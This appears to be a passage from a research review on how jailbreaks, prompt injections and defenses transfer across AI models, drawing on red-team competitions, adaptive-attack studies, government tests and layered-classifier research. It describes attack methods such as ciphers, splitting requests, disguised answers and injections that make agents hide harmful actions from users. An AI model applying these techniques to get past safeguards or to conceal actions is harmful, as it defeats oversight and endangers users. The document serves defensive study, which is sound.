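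The distinction would matter against an adaptive attacker, who would look for a prompt that affects the large model but not the draft. Cai and colleagues argue that this is difficult because the two models divide text into different tokens, which complicates an automated white-box search, but they didn't test it. An attacker might not need such a search, since a very small model can't follow a complicated cipher that a large one can decode. Its drafts would be harmless nonsense, and the prompt would pass. This is a practical version of the problem in Ball and colleagues' theorem about filters weaker than the models they protect.

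### Which defenses move

Whether a defense moves depends mostly on what form it takes:

| Defense | What can move unchanged | What a new model still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety fine-tuning | Weight changes, mainly among versions of the same pretrained model | A new training run, using the same examples or principles |
| Safety instructions and refusal examples | The text | Tests of its effect on attacks and on harmless requests |
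| Steering directions and internal harm detectors | Usually nothing | A map from the old model, or a new direction or detector |
| Guard models | The whole guard | Tests with the new model, and a policy and threshold that suit its users |

Defenses that use text, as most jailbreaks do, move most easily between models. Refusal examples, for instance, reduced successful attacks on dozens of models. The claim that defenses don't generalize is therefore too broad, though it is true of weight changes between unrelated models. The evidence better supports a different criticism, that the portable defenses either make models refuse too many harmless requests or have not yet been tested against attackers who know how they work.

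These experiments don't settle whether attacks transfer better than defenses, because hardly anyone has measured both on the same models. Helm and colleagues moved defenses between models but used a fixed set of attacks, so their study has no comparable figures for attack transfer. Cai and colleagues measured how well attacks move from large models to small ones, but their guard was never tuned to a particular model, so they had no model-specific defense to compare. Niloy and Rahaman used the same attacks and defenses on both of their defended models, but did not develop any of them on one model and then move it to the other.

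Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to measuring both, since Helm and colleagues' transfer experiment made about 1.5 million model calls for roughly $1,000.

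## Evidence from public competitions and tests of deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far used open models and fixed collections of attacks. In public competitions and safety tests, skilled people try to break leading commercial models and change their approach when an attack fails. The results are harder to interpret, because nobody controls how much effort goes into attacking each model, but the conditions are closer to those a deployed system faces.

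### A competition to hijack AI agents

In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues published the results of a three-week public competition in indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with sponsorship from several AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes.

The competition had 41 scenarios. In 18, the AI agent used tools such as email or home automation. In 15 it worked on software, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. The participant controlled one piece of outside material and had to use it to make the agent take a specific harmful action. For example, the participant had to get an assistant that was checking for urgent emails to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss the deadline.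 In most scenarios, the participant also had to make the agent hide what had happened in its final answer.

Participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2% of the time. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the main results, participants broke Gemini in all 37 and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. On every model, the number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants didn't seem to be running out of working attacks.

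These rates are low partly because many attempts were drafts that participants tried before submitting a version for judging. But participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers rarely have.

More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Across all the models, the correlation between science scores and attack success was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's tests, Davies (2025) reported a similarly weak relationship for jailbreaks, with capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more than capability.

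### Attacks that broke the hardest target

To measure transfer, the researchers selected 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. They ran these once more on all 13 models and on two others. The share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model. It also depended heavily on which model the attacks had originally broken:

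| Attacks that had broken | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | More than 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Every attack had already succeeded once on its source model, so these figures are close to strict transfer rates. However, many of the attacks failed on the source model when tried a second time.

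Excluding the attacks that had originally broken Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, fewer than 2% of the collection worked on it. Attacks that had broken it often transferred to other models, as did attacks developed against robust image classifiers and against the harder-to-break Llama model in the suffix experiments.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack can get past strong safety training only by exploiting a fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions, and that many models share such weaknesses. Attacks on weaker models can use simpler tricks that stronger models have learned to resist.

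Selection could produce the same pattern. Suppose that attacks come in ten equally common strengths, from 1 to 10. Any attack of strength 3 or more breaks model A, but only attacks of strength 9 or 10 break model B. Every attack that breaks B will also break A, while only a quarter of those that break A will break B. Attacks from B transfer better because only strong attacks succeed against B, even if they don't exploit a different kind of weakness.

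Which explanation is right matters more to defenders than to attackers, because a weakness shared by many models might have a single remedy. Attackers benefit from developing attacks on the hardest model available in either case. Both explanations can also be true, since exploiting a widely shared weakness might be what makes an attack strong.

The scenarios may also explain part of the pattern. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in a minority of scenarios, and those may be scenarios where any model is easy to attack. The attacks on other models came from a wider range of scenarios. Comparing attacks that broke Claude with attacks that broke Qwen in the same scenarios would show how much the scenarios matter.

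The researchers also warn that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, which may have inflated the measured transfer rate. For example, a participant might have refined an attack on four weaker models before it broke Claude Opus 4.5. It would then count as a Claude attack that transferred to the other four, even though the participant had developed it on those models. The organizers hid the models' names, but participants could still switch between models.

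The range of 44% to 81% comes from only 44 attacks, so chance alone could move either figure by about 12 to 15 percentage points. A few skilled participants also influenced the results disproportionately, and attacks by the same person tend to succeed or fail together. The direction of the asymmetry is therefore much more certain than its size.

The competition also produced attacks that worked across different requests and models. The researchers looked for groups of nearly identical successful attacks and found five that covered at least three scenarios each. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all written by one participant, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. They made the agent treat the attacker's text as instructions with special authority. This is good evidence that one idea can break many companies' models with only small changes in wording. It doesn't show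 how reliably the idea works, because the researchers didn't count how often similar attacks failed.

### Defenses against attackers who adapt

The competition tested models, most of them without any added defense. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks and largely or completely broke all 12:

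| Kind of defense | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markings in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detectors | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 2 | 95% for one, every test for the other |

Circuit Breakers, one of the defenses in the second row, had stopped nearly all of Rando and colleagues' image jailbreaks on Chameleon. Nasr and colleagues bypassed it on every request with text attacks. The two tests used different models, so the comparison isn't exact, but a defense that holds up well against one kind of adaptive attack can evidently fail against another.

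The original evaluations mostly used fixed sets of published attacks or automated searches that were not adapted to the defense. A defense trained on attacks very similar to the published ones might block 99 out of 100 of them. Its measured attack success rate would be 1%, but that would be weak evidence of how well it stops new attacks, which people will write because the blocked ones no longer work. For one of the trained defenses, the attack success rate was 2% with a fixed set of attacks and 96% with an adaptive search. Nasr and colleagues add that defenses with near-perfect scores on public tests were often among the easiest to break.

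The same doubt applies to the refusal examples that Helm and colleagues moved between models. After the move, the examples may have blocked only old attacks.

Nasr and colleagues showed that a few general attack procedures work against many defenses if the attacker reruns them for each defense. Because they fitted their attacks to each defense, they did not measure whether attacks transfer. The defenses had to stop new attacks without any changes, so only the attacker could adapt. Defenses in practice are in the same position, at least until the developer notices the attack.

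The conditions favored the attacker in other ways. The researchers set no strict limit on computing power, and their automated search could see each detector's confidence scores, which a real service would normally hide. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded on every case. The human result reflects many people's combined attempts, so it doesn't show how often a single attacker would succeed.

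Some training does seem to generalize to new attacks. Nasr and colleagues note that adversarial training gave image classifiers meaningful protection only when developers kept generating new attacks against the model during training. OpenAI has trained its recent models against an automated attacker. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests with attackers not used in the model's training. Some could adapt their approach over several turns of a conversation. GPT-6 Astra resisted these better than earlier OpenAI models did, even though they were quite different from the attackers used in training.

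OpenAI reports that on its cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that gap may come from the choice of attacks, because the fixed tests in the system card use prompts designed to break earlier GPT models, which puts those models at a disadvantage. In tests of indirect prompt injection, the share of attacks that succeeded fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%, but OpenAI used the same general type of automated attacker for training and testing.

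OpenAI's results are therefore weaker evidence than an independent attempt to break the model would be. Still, they are some evidence that a defense can stop some attacks its designers have not seen.

### Government tests for universal jailbreaks

AISI looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across harmful requests to a single system. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that, as of December 2025, its testers had found at least one in every system whose safeguards they had tested. This fits Wolf and colleagues' theorem, but neither the finding nor the theorem shows that any single jailbreak works on more than one system.

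AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart and found that the second took about 40 times as much expert time to jailbreak for biological misuse. Davies gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours. The newer safeguards made jailbreaks harder to find, but the finished jailbreaks worked about equally well on both systems.

Protection was also very uneven. Davies reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, while those for other harmful content took 10 minutes. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Developers had put much more work into preventing biological misuse than most other harms, and that work evidently didn't protect the rest of the system as well.

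The newest results come mostly from tests of cyber misuse. In 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak took six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not check whether the final version stopped the jailbreak because of a configuration problem.

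Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. According to the security company Penligent, the model's system card says that AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the ones that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

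The figures of seven hours in 2025 and six hours in 2026 are for different kinds of misuse, so they can't show whether there was progress between those years. Both are much longer than the 10 minutes that was once enough.

Testers can automate some of this work. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It searches for a new jailbreak by repeatedly querying the live target, so it may work on many systems even if each jailbreak it finds works on only one.

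AISI's times don't directly show how much effort a criminal would need. In one round of tests on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, its internal policies and the reasoning of its safety monitors, and switched off some protections so that AISI could test the others separately. An outsider would have none of this and might take far longer. But an outsider could keep trying for months, and would probably need help with only one harmful task rather than a jailbreak that works for many.

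### The same attacks on four companies' models

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested whether one attack works on several companies' models by sending the same attacks to all of them. They ran the tests for the nonprofit FAR.AI in June and July 2026. They combined 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,500 jailbreaks. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together the other 500 without fitting them to any particular model.

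The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A jailbreak counted as universal if it drew harmful help on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these five areas. The cost is an estimate of what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search:

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random jailbreaks | Universal, of 500 expert jailbreaks | Cost to find one |
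|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

Of the 500 expert jailbreaks tried on both Grok and Gemini, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini. These counts total 616, so at least 116 jailbreaks must have been universal on both models, though not necessarily in the same area of harm. This is strong evidence that unchanged text can break models from different companies.

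The judging was also stricter than in many jailbreak studies. An answer counted as a successful jailbreak only if it complied, was relevant and contained enough of the harmful information requested. Human reviewers checked 600 answers and found that the automated judges had counted 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. The true number of universal jailbreaks could therefore be higher.

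But none of the 1,500 was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or on their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. As in the prompt injection competition, attacks transferred easily among weakly defended models but mostly failed on the strongest ones. Some techniques raised success rates on both Grok and Gemini in every area, while others raised them on one model or in one area and had no effect, or lowered them, elsewhere.

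Protection didn't always spread evenly within one company's models either. Ten of the expert jailbreaks were universal for biological misuse on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the study, argues that every weakness it found has a known defense that other leading developers already use. If so, the gap between the models comes from differences in investment, and defensive methods generalize quite well from one company to another. That seems plausible, since both Anthropic and OpenAI have stopped these attacks. But FAR.AI tested each company's existing safeguards and didn't try adding the missing ones to Grok or Gemini.

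The study also left out attacks that adapt to their target, and the results for GPT-5.5 suggest that this makes a large difference. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 jailbreaks was universal on GPT-5.5, but AISI's testers had earlier developed a universal jailbreak for it in only six hours. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI had updated its safeguards between them and AISI may have had special access. Still, a developer who saw only FAR.AI's result could have concluded that GPT-5.5 was safe from universal jailbreaks.

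Newer models still differ in how well they resist jailbreaks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which runs the same private tests on each company's models, reported in November 2026 that a single jailbreak attempt for chemical misuse had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon. Even the lower rate would concern a developer whose attackers can try many times.

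### Reported cases that are harder to check

*Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, August 2026) reported that researchers had bypassed both systems' safeguards with one technique, which encrypts harmful instructions to conceal them. The claim is credible, since FAR.AI had just found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked on models from the same two families. But it comes from the researchers who described the technique, and a success on each system doesn't establish a transfer rate. Measuring that rate would require running the same attacks on both systems, counting the failures, and sending the unencrypted requests as a control.

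There is even less evidence that attacks transfer from small models to large ones. In September 2026, a guest on CyberScoop's podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described jailbreaks found on small open models that worked directly on leading commercial systems. Earlier experiments make this believable, but we can't know from one anecdote how many other jailbreaks failed to transfer.

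Posts on social media are even weaker evidence. A screenshot of a harmful answer may come from a lucky attempt, a request the model would have answered anyway, or a prompt the user rewrote for each system. Even genuine screenshots from two systems would show only that both can fail.

### What outsiders can't see

The companies' systems contain layers that outsiders can't examine separately. Dziemian and colleagues asked developers to turn off their filters, so the competition measured how well the models themselves resisted attack. OpenAI's jailbreak tests also left out the classifiers that protect its products. FAR.AI, by contrast, tested the services as customers receive them. When a jailbreak failed on Claude Fable 5, the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had refused or a separate filter had stopped it. This distinction matters for generalization because filters are much easier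 to move between models than safety training is.

Attackers also put more effort into some models than others, making about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition and about 19,600 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. This probably doesn't explain the 17-fold difference in attack success rates between the two, since most models attracted between 130 and 160 participants and the number of participants didn't predict how often attacks on a model succeeded. Uneven effort matters more for claims that a model has no universal jailbreak, because those claims depend on how hard people looked for one.

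Testers also withhold much of what they find, for good reason. AISI didn't name the two systems in its 40-fold comparison, so outsiders can't work out which change in safeguards made the difference. Developers usually block the attacks testers report, so a later attempt to repeat a result may fail even if the original attack transferred.

The attacks that testers do publish can also be misleading. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, chosen because they failed on all of the closed models. An estimate of how often attacks transfer to closed models would be zero if it were based on that collection.

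## What shared weaknesses do to layered defenses

Deployed systems usually have several safeguards, an approach known as defense in depth, so that an attack causes harm only if all of them fail. But attacks can also transfer within a single system. A prompt that fools the main model may also fool the guard meant to catch its mistakes.

### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose a system has three layers, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, the share of attacks that get past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

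Now suppose that a fifth of each layer's misses have a common cause, such as a disguise that none of the layers can read. Those attacks make up 2% of the total and get past every layer. The other misses, 8% per layer, are still independent, so the joint miss rate is about

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.08³ = 0.0205

Because the three layers share a blind spot, about 2% of attacks get past all of them, 20 times the rate for independent layers. Fixing a shared weakness helps far more than adding another layer. A fourth layer with the same blind spot would lower the rate only from 2.05% to 2.00%, while halving the share of each layer's misses that the blind spot causes would lower it to 1.07%.

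For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the overlap depends on the correlation ρ between their misses:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If both layers miss 10% of attacks and the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.4, the joint miss rate is 1% + 3.6% = 4.6%. The second layer cuts the miss rate by more than half, but a layer with independent misses would cut it by 90%.

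These calculations assume that attacks arrive at random, so they understate the risk from an attacker who searches for shared failures. An attacker who finds one prompt among the 2% can reuse it until the developer blocks it.

Even independent layers offer less protection if the system reveals which layer blocked a prompt. At the rates above, getting past three independent layers by blind trial takes about 1,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can work on one layer at a time and then combine the tricks that worked might need only about ten attempts per layer.

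### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote of their results. The promised reliability depends on the programs failing independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

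Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another and accepted a program only if it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

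Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 of the tests, at least two programs failed. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such tests, roughly a tenth as many. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in theory but goes wrong when the computer rounds its numbers. Programs from different universities also shared faults.

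Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, and that ordinary testing may catch unusual mistakes but miss shared ones. Something similar could happen with AI safeguards if developers test them all on the same published jailbreaks.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had described it inaccurately. A recent repetition, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), supports the original finding. AI coding agents given the same specification produced 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult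 or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed on 387 tests on average, while a group of three deciding by majority vote failed on 131. About two-thirds of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. Redundancy can therefore be worth having even when failures are clearly correlated, as long as nobody estimates its reliability by assuming that failures are independent.

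### Why separate work produces shared failures

The theory of design diversity explains how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Ron and colleagues trace it to Eckhardt and Lee, who showed that independent development doesn't guarantee independent failure. The same mathematics applies to safeguards. Let θ be the probability that a newly built safeguard misses a particular attack. If two teams build safeguards separately by the same method, the probability that both miss a randomly chosen attack is

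E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over all attacks, and Var(θ) measures how much attacks differ in difficulty. The first term is the joint miss rate if the layers missed attacks independently. The second is zero only if every attack is equally hard to catch.

Suppose that 90% of attacks are easy to catch and each safeguard misses 1% of these, while the other 10% are hard and each safeguard misses 91% of these. Each safeguard then misses 10% of attacks overall, as before. But three safeguards together miss about 7.5%, not 0.1%, although they have nothing in common except that the same attacks are hard for all of them.

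Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to programs developed by different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose that half of all attacks are ciphers and half are personas. One safeguard misses 18% of ciphers and 2% of personas, and the other misses 2% of ciphers and 18% of personas. Each misses 10% of attacks overall, but together they miss 0.36%, less than the 1% expected if their failures were independent. A developer should therefore look for a layer that is strong where the existing ones are weak, even if a more accurate layer is available.

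Independence between layers is hard to prove by testing. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of attacks get past every layer, a tester must run about 3,000 attacks and have at least one layer stop each of them. Showing that the rate is below one in a million, with the same confidence, takes about three million attacks. Even then, the result covers only attacks like the ones in the test.

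### How often AI models make the same mistakes

*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) says a key unanswered question is whether an AI agent's protection layers fail independently enough for defense in depth to work. There is more evidence about ordinary mistakes, and most of it is discouraging.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, especially if both are accurate. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on the test, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

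*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Still, according to the paper, the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically only 0.1 to 0.3.

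Using models from different families to check each other may catch few additional errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this with 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. When one type of probe was used to read the models' internal activations, errors had a correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But the share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

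Under the formula for two layers, if each model accepts 10% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors by 0.1 reduces the share that both accept by only 0.9 percentage points. Across all pairs, that share ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A developer choosing a second model to check the first should therefore consider its accuracy as well as its family.

The figures come from ordinary claims rather than attacks, so they don't measure how often a jailbreak would fool two guards. But they suggest that buying models from two companies does little to guarantee that the models will fail independently.

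### Measuring whole stacks of safeguards

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint failures in safeguards that check an AI agent's proposed actions before the agent carries them out. Four of the safeguards were language models acting as judges. Another was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for dangerous patterns in the text of an action. The table covers 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked:

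| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The rules were less accurate than the second judge but much more useful when combined with the first. Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang also found that adding rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. Testing a safeguard alone can therefore give a poor idea of what it will add to a system.

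The rules missed 52.9% of an unfamiliar set of actions, and anyone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Yang didn't test attackers who adapt, and the 1.3% figure is based on seven joint misses, too few to establish that the misses are independent.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) used an adaptive attack on Vicuna-7B, an old open model that they surrounded with seven safeguards, including a guard model, two probes, a safety prompt and a filter for improbable wording. Without any safeguards, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. Used alone, the guard model cut that to 3%, while none of the other six cut it below 65%.

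With all seven in place, the attack succeeded 2% of the time, which is not clearly better than the guard alone. The researchers then removed the guard and attacked the other six together. They had predicted a success rate of 47% from tests of each safeguard separately, but the actual rate was 57%. The rate was 65% against the best of the six alone, so the extra layers helped, but by less than half as much as predicted.

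Much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests were easy to get answered whichever safeguard was in place, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts. Accounting for these differences between requests removed 71% of the correlation between the six weaker safeguards on Vicuna, but only 34% on Llama-2, which refuses more.

The full stack also refused 83% of a set of harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, including 23 out of 100 that no single safeguard refused. When any layer can block a request, the system has the false alarms of every layer. The stack also still depended on one good layer, which a different attack method got past 19% of the time.

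### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's guard models are the best-documented layered defense at a major company. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway through.

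Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak that would get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found one. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so it was impractical to deploy.

The researchers later ran a sample of the participants' prompts with different layers switched on. Attacks succeeded 14% of the time with safety training alone, 2% with the prompt classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Each layer evidently caught attacks that the others missed. But the researchers didn't report a rate for the answer classifier alone in this comparison, so we can't calculate how independent the two classifiers' misses were.

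A later version, built to block help with chemical weapons, was far more practical. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. In automated tests, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to less than 5%.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then found two kinds of attack that got past this design. One scatters a harmful request across a long and otherwise harmless prompt. The other makes the model disguise its answer so that it looks harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the prompt. The two classifiers shared a weakness because neither saw the whole exchange.

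The researchers replaced them with a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. This took more compute, so they added a lightweight first stage that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads the protected model's activations.

The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

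| Design | Serious jailbreaks found | Computing cost, compared with the first design | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

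The savings are clearly large, but the security gains are less certain. At the third design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 serious jailbreaks, so finding only one could easily be luck. Testers found no universal jailbreak in about 1,736 hours of work on the final design. Experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

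Layers can also make a successful attack less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested how well Claude Opus 4 answered hard science questions under two attacks that split up requests and disguised the answers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. An attacker who gets past every layer this way may therefore get worse help, though other attacks might reduce accuracy less.

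### Guards that fail separately

Guard models don't always share weaknesses. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested four guard models that read images and text together. They made nearly invisible changes to harmless photographs so that a guard would classify the photographs as unsafe. The altered images fooled the guard they were made for in 75.6% to 85.9% of cases, but fooled the other guards in only 0.7% to 3.7%.

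The researchers attribute the difference to the guards' different vision encoders. The attack hardly transferred even between two guards with similar designs but different base models. By contrast, attacks on the image purifiers in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* transferred about 80% of the time.

However, Shi and colleagues' attack caused false alarms, and an attack that hides harmful content might transfer better or worse. Shi and colleagues also weren't trying to make the images transfer, since in their scenario a company sabotages a competitor and would prefer its own guard to keep working.

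Guards that fail independently make it harder to get harmful content through, but they also make false alarms easier to cause. If any guard can block a request, an attacker who wants harmless requests blocked has to fool only one. Four independent guards would give that attacker four chances to disrupt the service.

### What makes layers different

Layers can differ in their training data, their base model, what they read, and whether they rely on a learned judgment at all.

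A guard built from the same base model as the system it protects is convenient because it handles the same languages and formats, but it may inherit the same errors. If disguising a harmful request weakens the base model's internal signal of harm, both the main model and the guard may treat the request as harmless. This is a serious concern because, in Chang and colleagues' experiment, two safety-trained copies from one pretraining run were vulnerable to almost exactly the same jailbreaks.

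Further training can reduce shared weaknesses, because a guard model learns to classify requests instead of answering them. Anthropic's 2025 prototype used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to protect the same model. It resisted attacks well, but its very high refusal rate makes that result less impressive.

Cunningham and colleagues trained the later system's probe and two separate classifiers on similar data. The probe's scores correlated less with those of a separate classifier than the two classifiers' scores did with each other, even though the probe reads the protected model directly and might be expected to share that model's errors. How a safeguard reads an exchange may therefore matter as much as which model it comes from.

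At least one layer needs access to everything required to recognize the harm. The attacks on the separate prompt and answer classifiers showed that giving each layer a different part of the exchange isn't enough.

Some limits don't depend on recognizing harm. If an agent has no permission to delete files, no prompt can make it delete them. A limit on how many requests a user can send won't stop a jailbreak that already works, but it makes searching for one much slower. These limits are unlikely to share a language model's blind spots. They are most useful against harmful actions and repeated attempts, and they do little if a single answer contains the dangerous information.

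All the layers still depend on the software that connects them. During the test of Anthropic's 2025 prototype, a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the answer classifier had detected harm. A bug like this could disable several working safeguards at once, no matter how differently they were trained.

### Responding after a breach

An attack that works on several companies' models also gives those companies a reason to share warnings. Suppose one jailbreak works on three services, whose developers would discover it on their own after 10, 30 and 50 days and then each need two days to block it. The services would be vulnerable for a combined total of 96 days. If the first developer told the others immediately, the total would fall to 36 days.

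A developer could use such a warning to update a constitutional classifier. Because the training data comes from written rules and known attack techniques, the developer can add the newly reported technique, generate new examples and retrain the classifier. Another company could do the same with its own models, even if it couldn't use the original classifier. A breach can also lead to a broader repair. Cunningham and colleagues changed what the classifier reads, which addressed two whole classes of attack instead of blocking particular prompts.

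But this is evidence that one company can repair its own system. It doesn't show how quickly other companies could use the same report or how much protection they would gain.

A report of an attack should be most useful when the attack also works on other models. In the prompt injection competition, attacks that had broken the model that was hardest to break often worked on the others, but attacks on the weakest model almost never worked on the hardest. The best-defended companies may therefore help everyone with their reports but learn little from the reports of weaker companies.

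Blocking a reported attack may also leave close variants working, as the UK AI Security Institute expected with the jailbreaks it reported in GPT-5.6. A warning may come too late for open models, because a developer can release safer weights but can't make people stop using the old ones.

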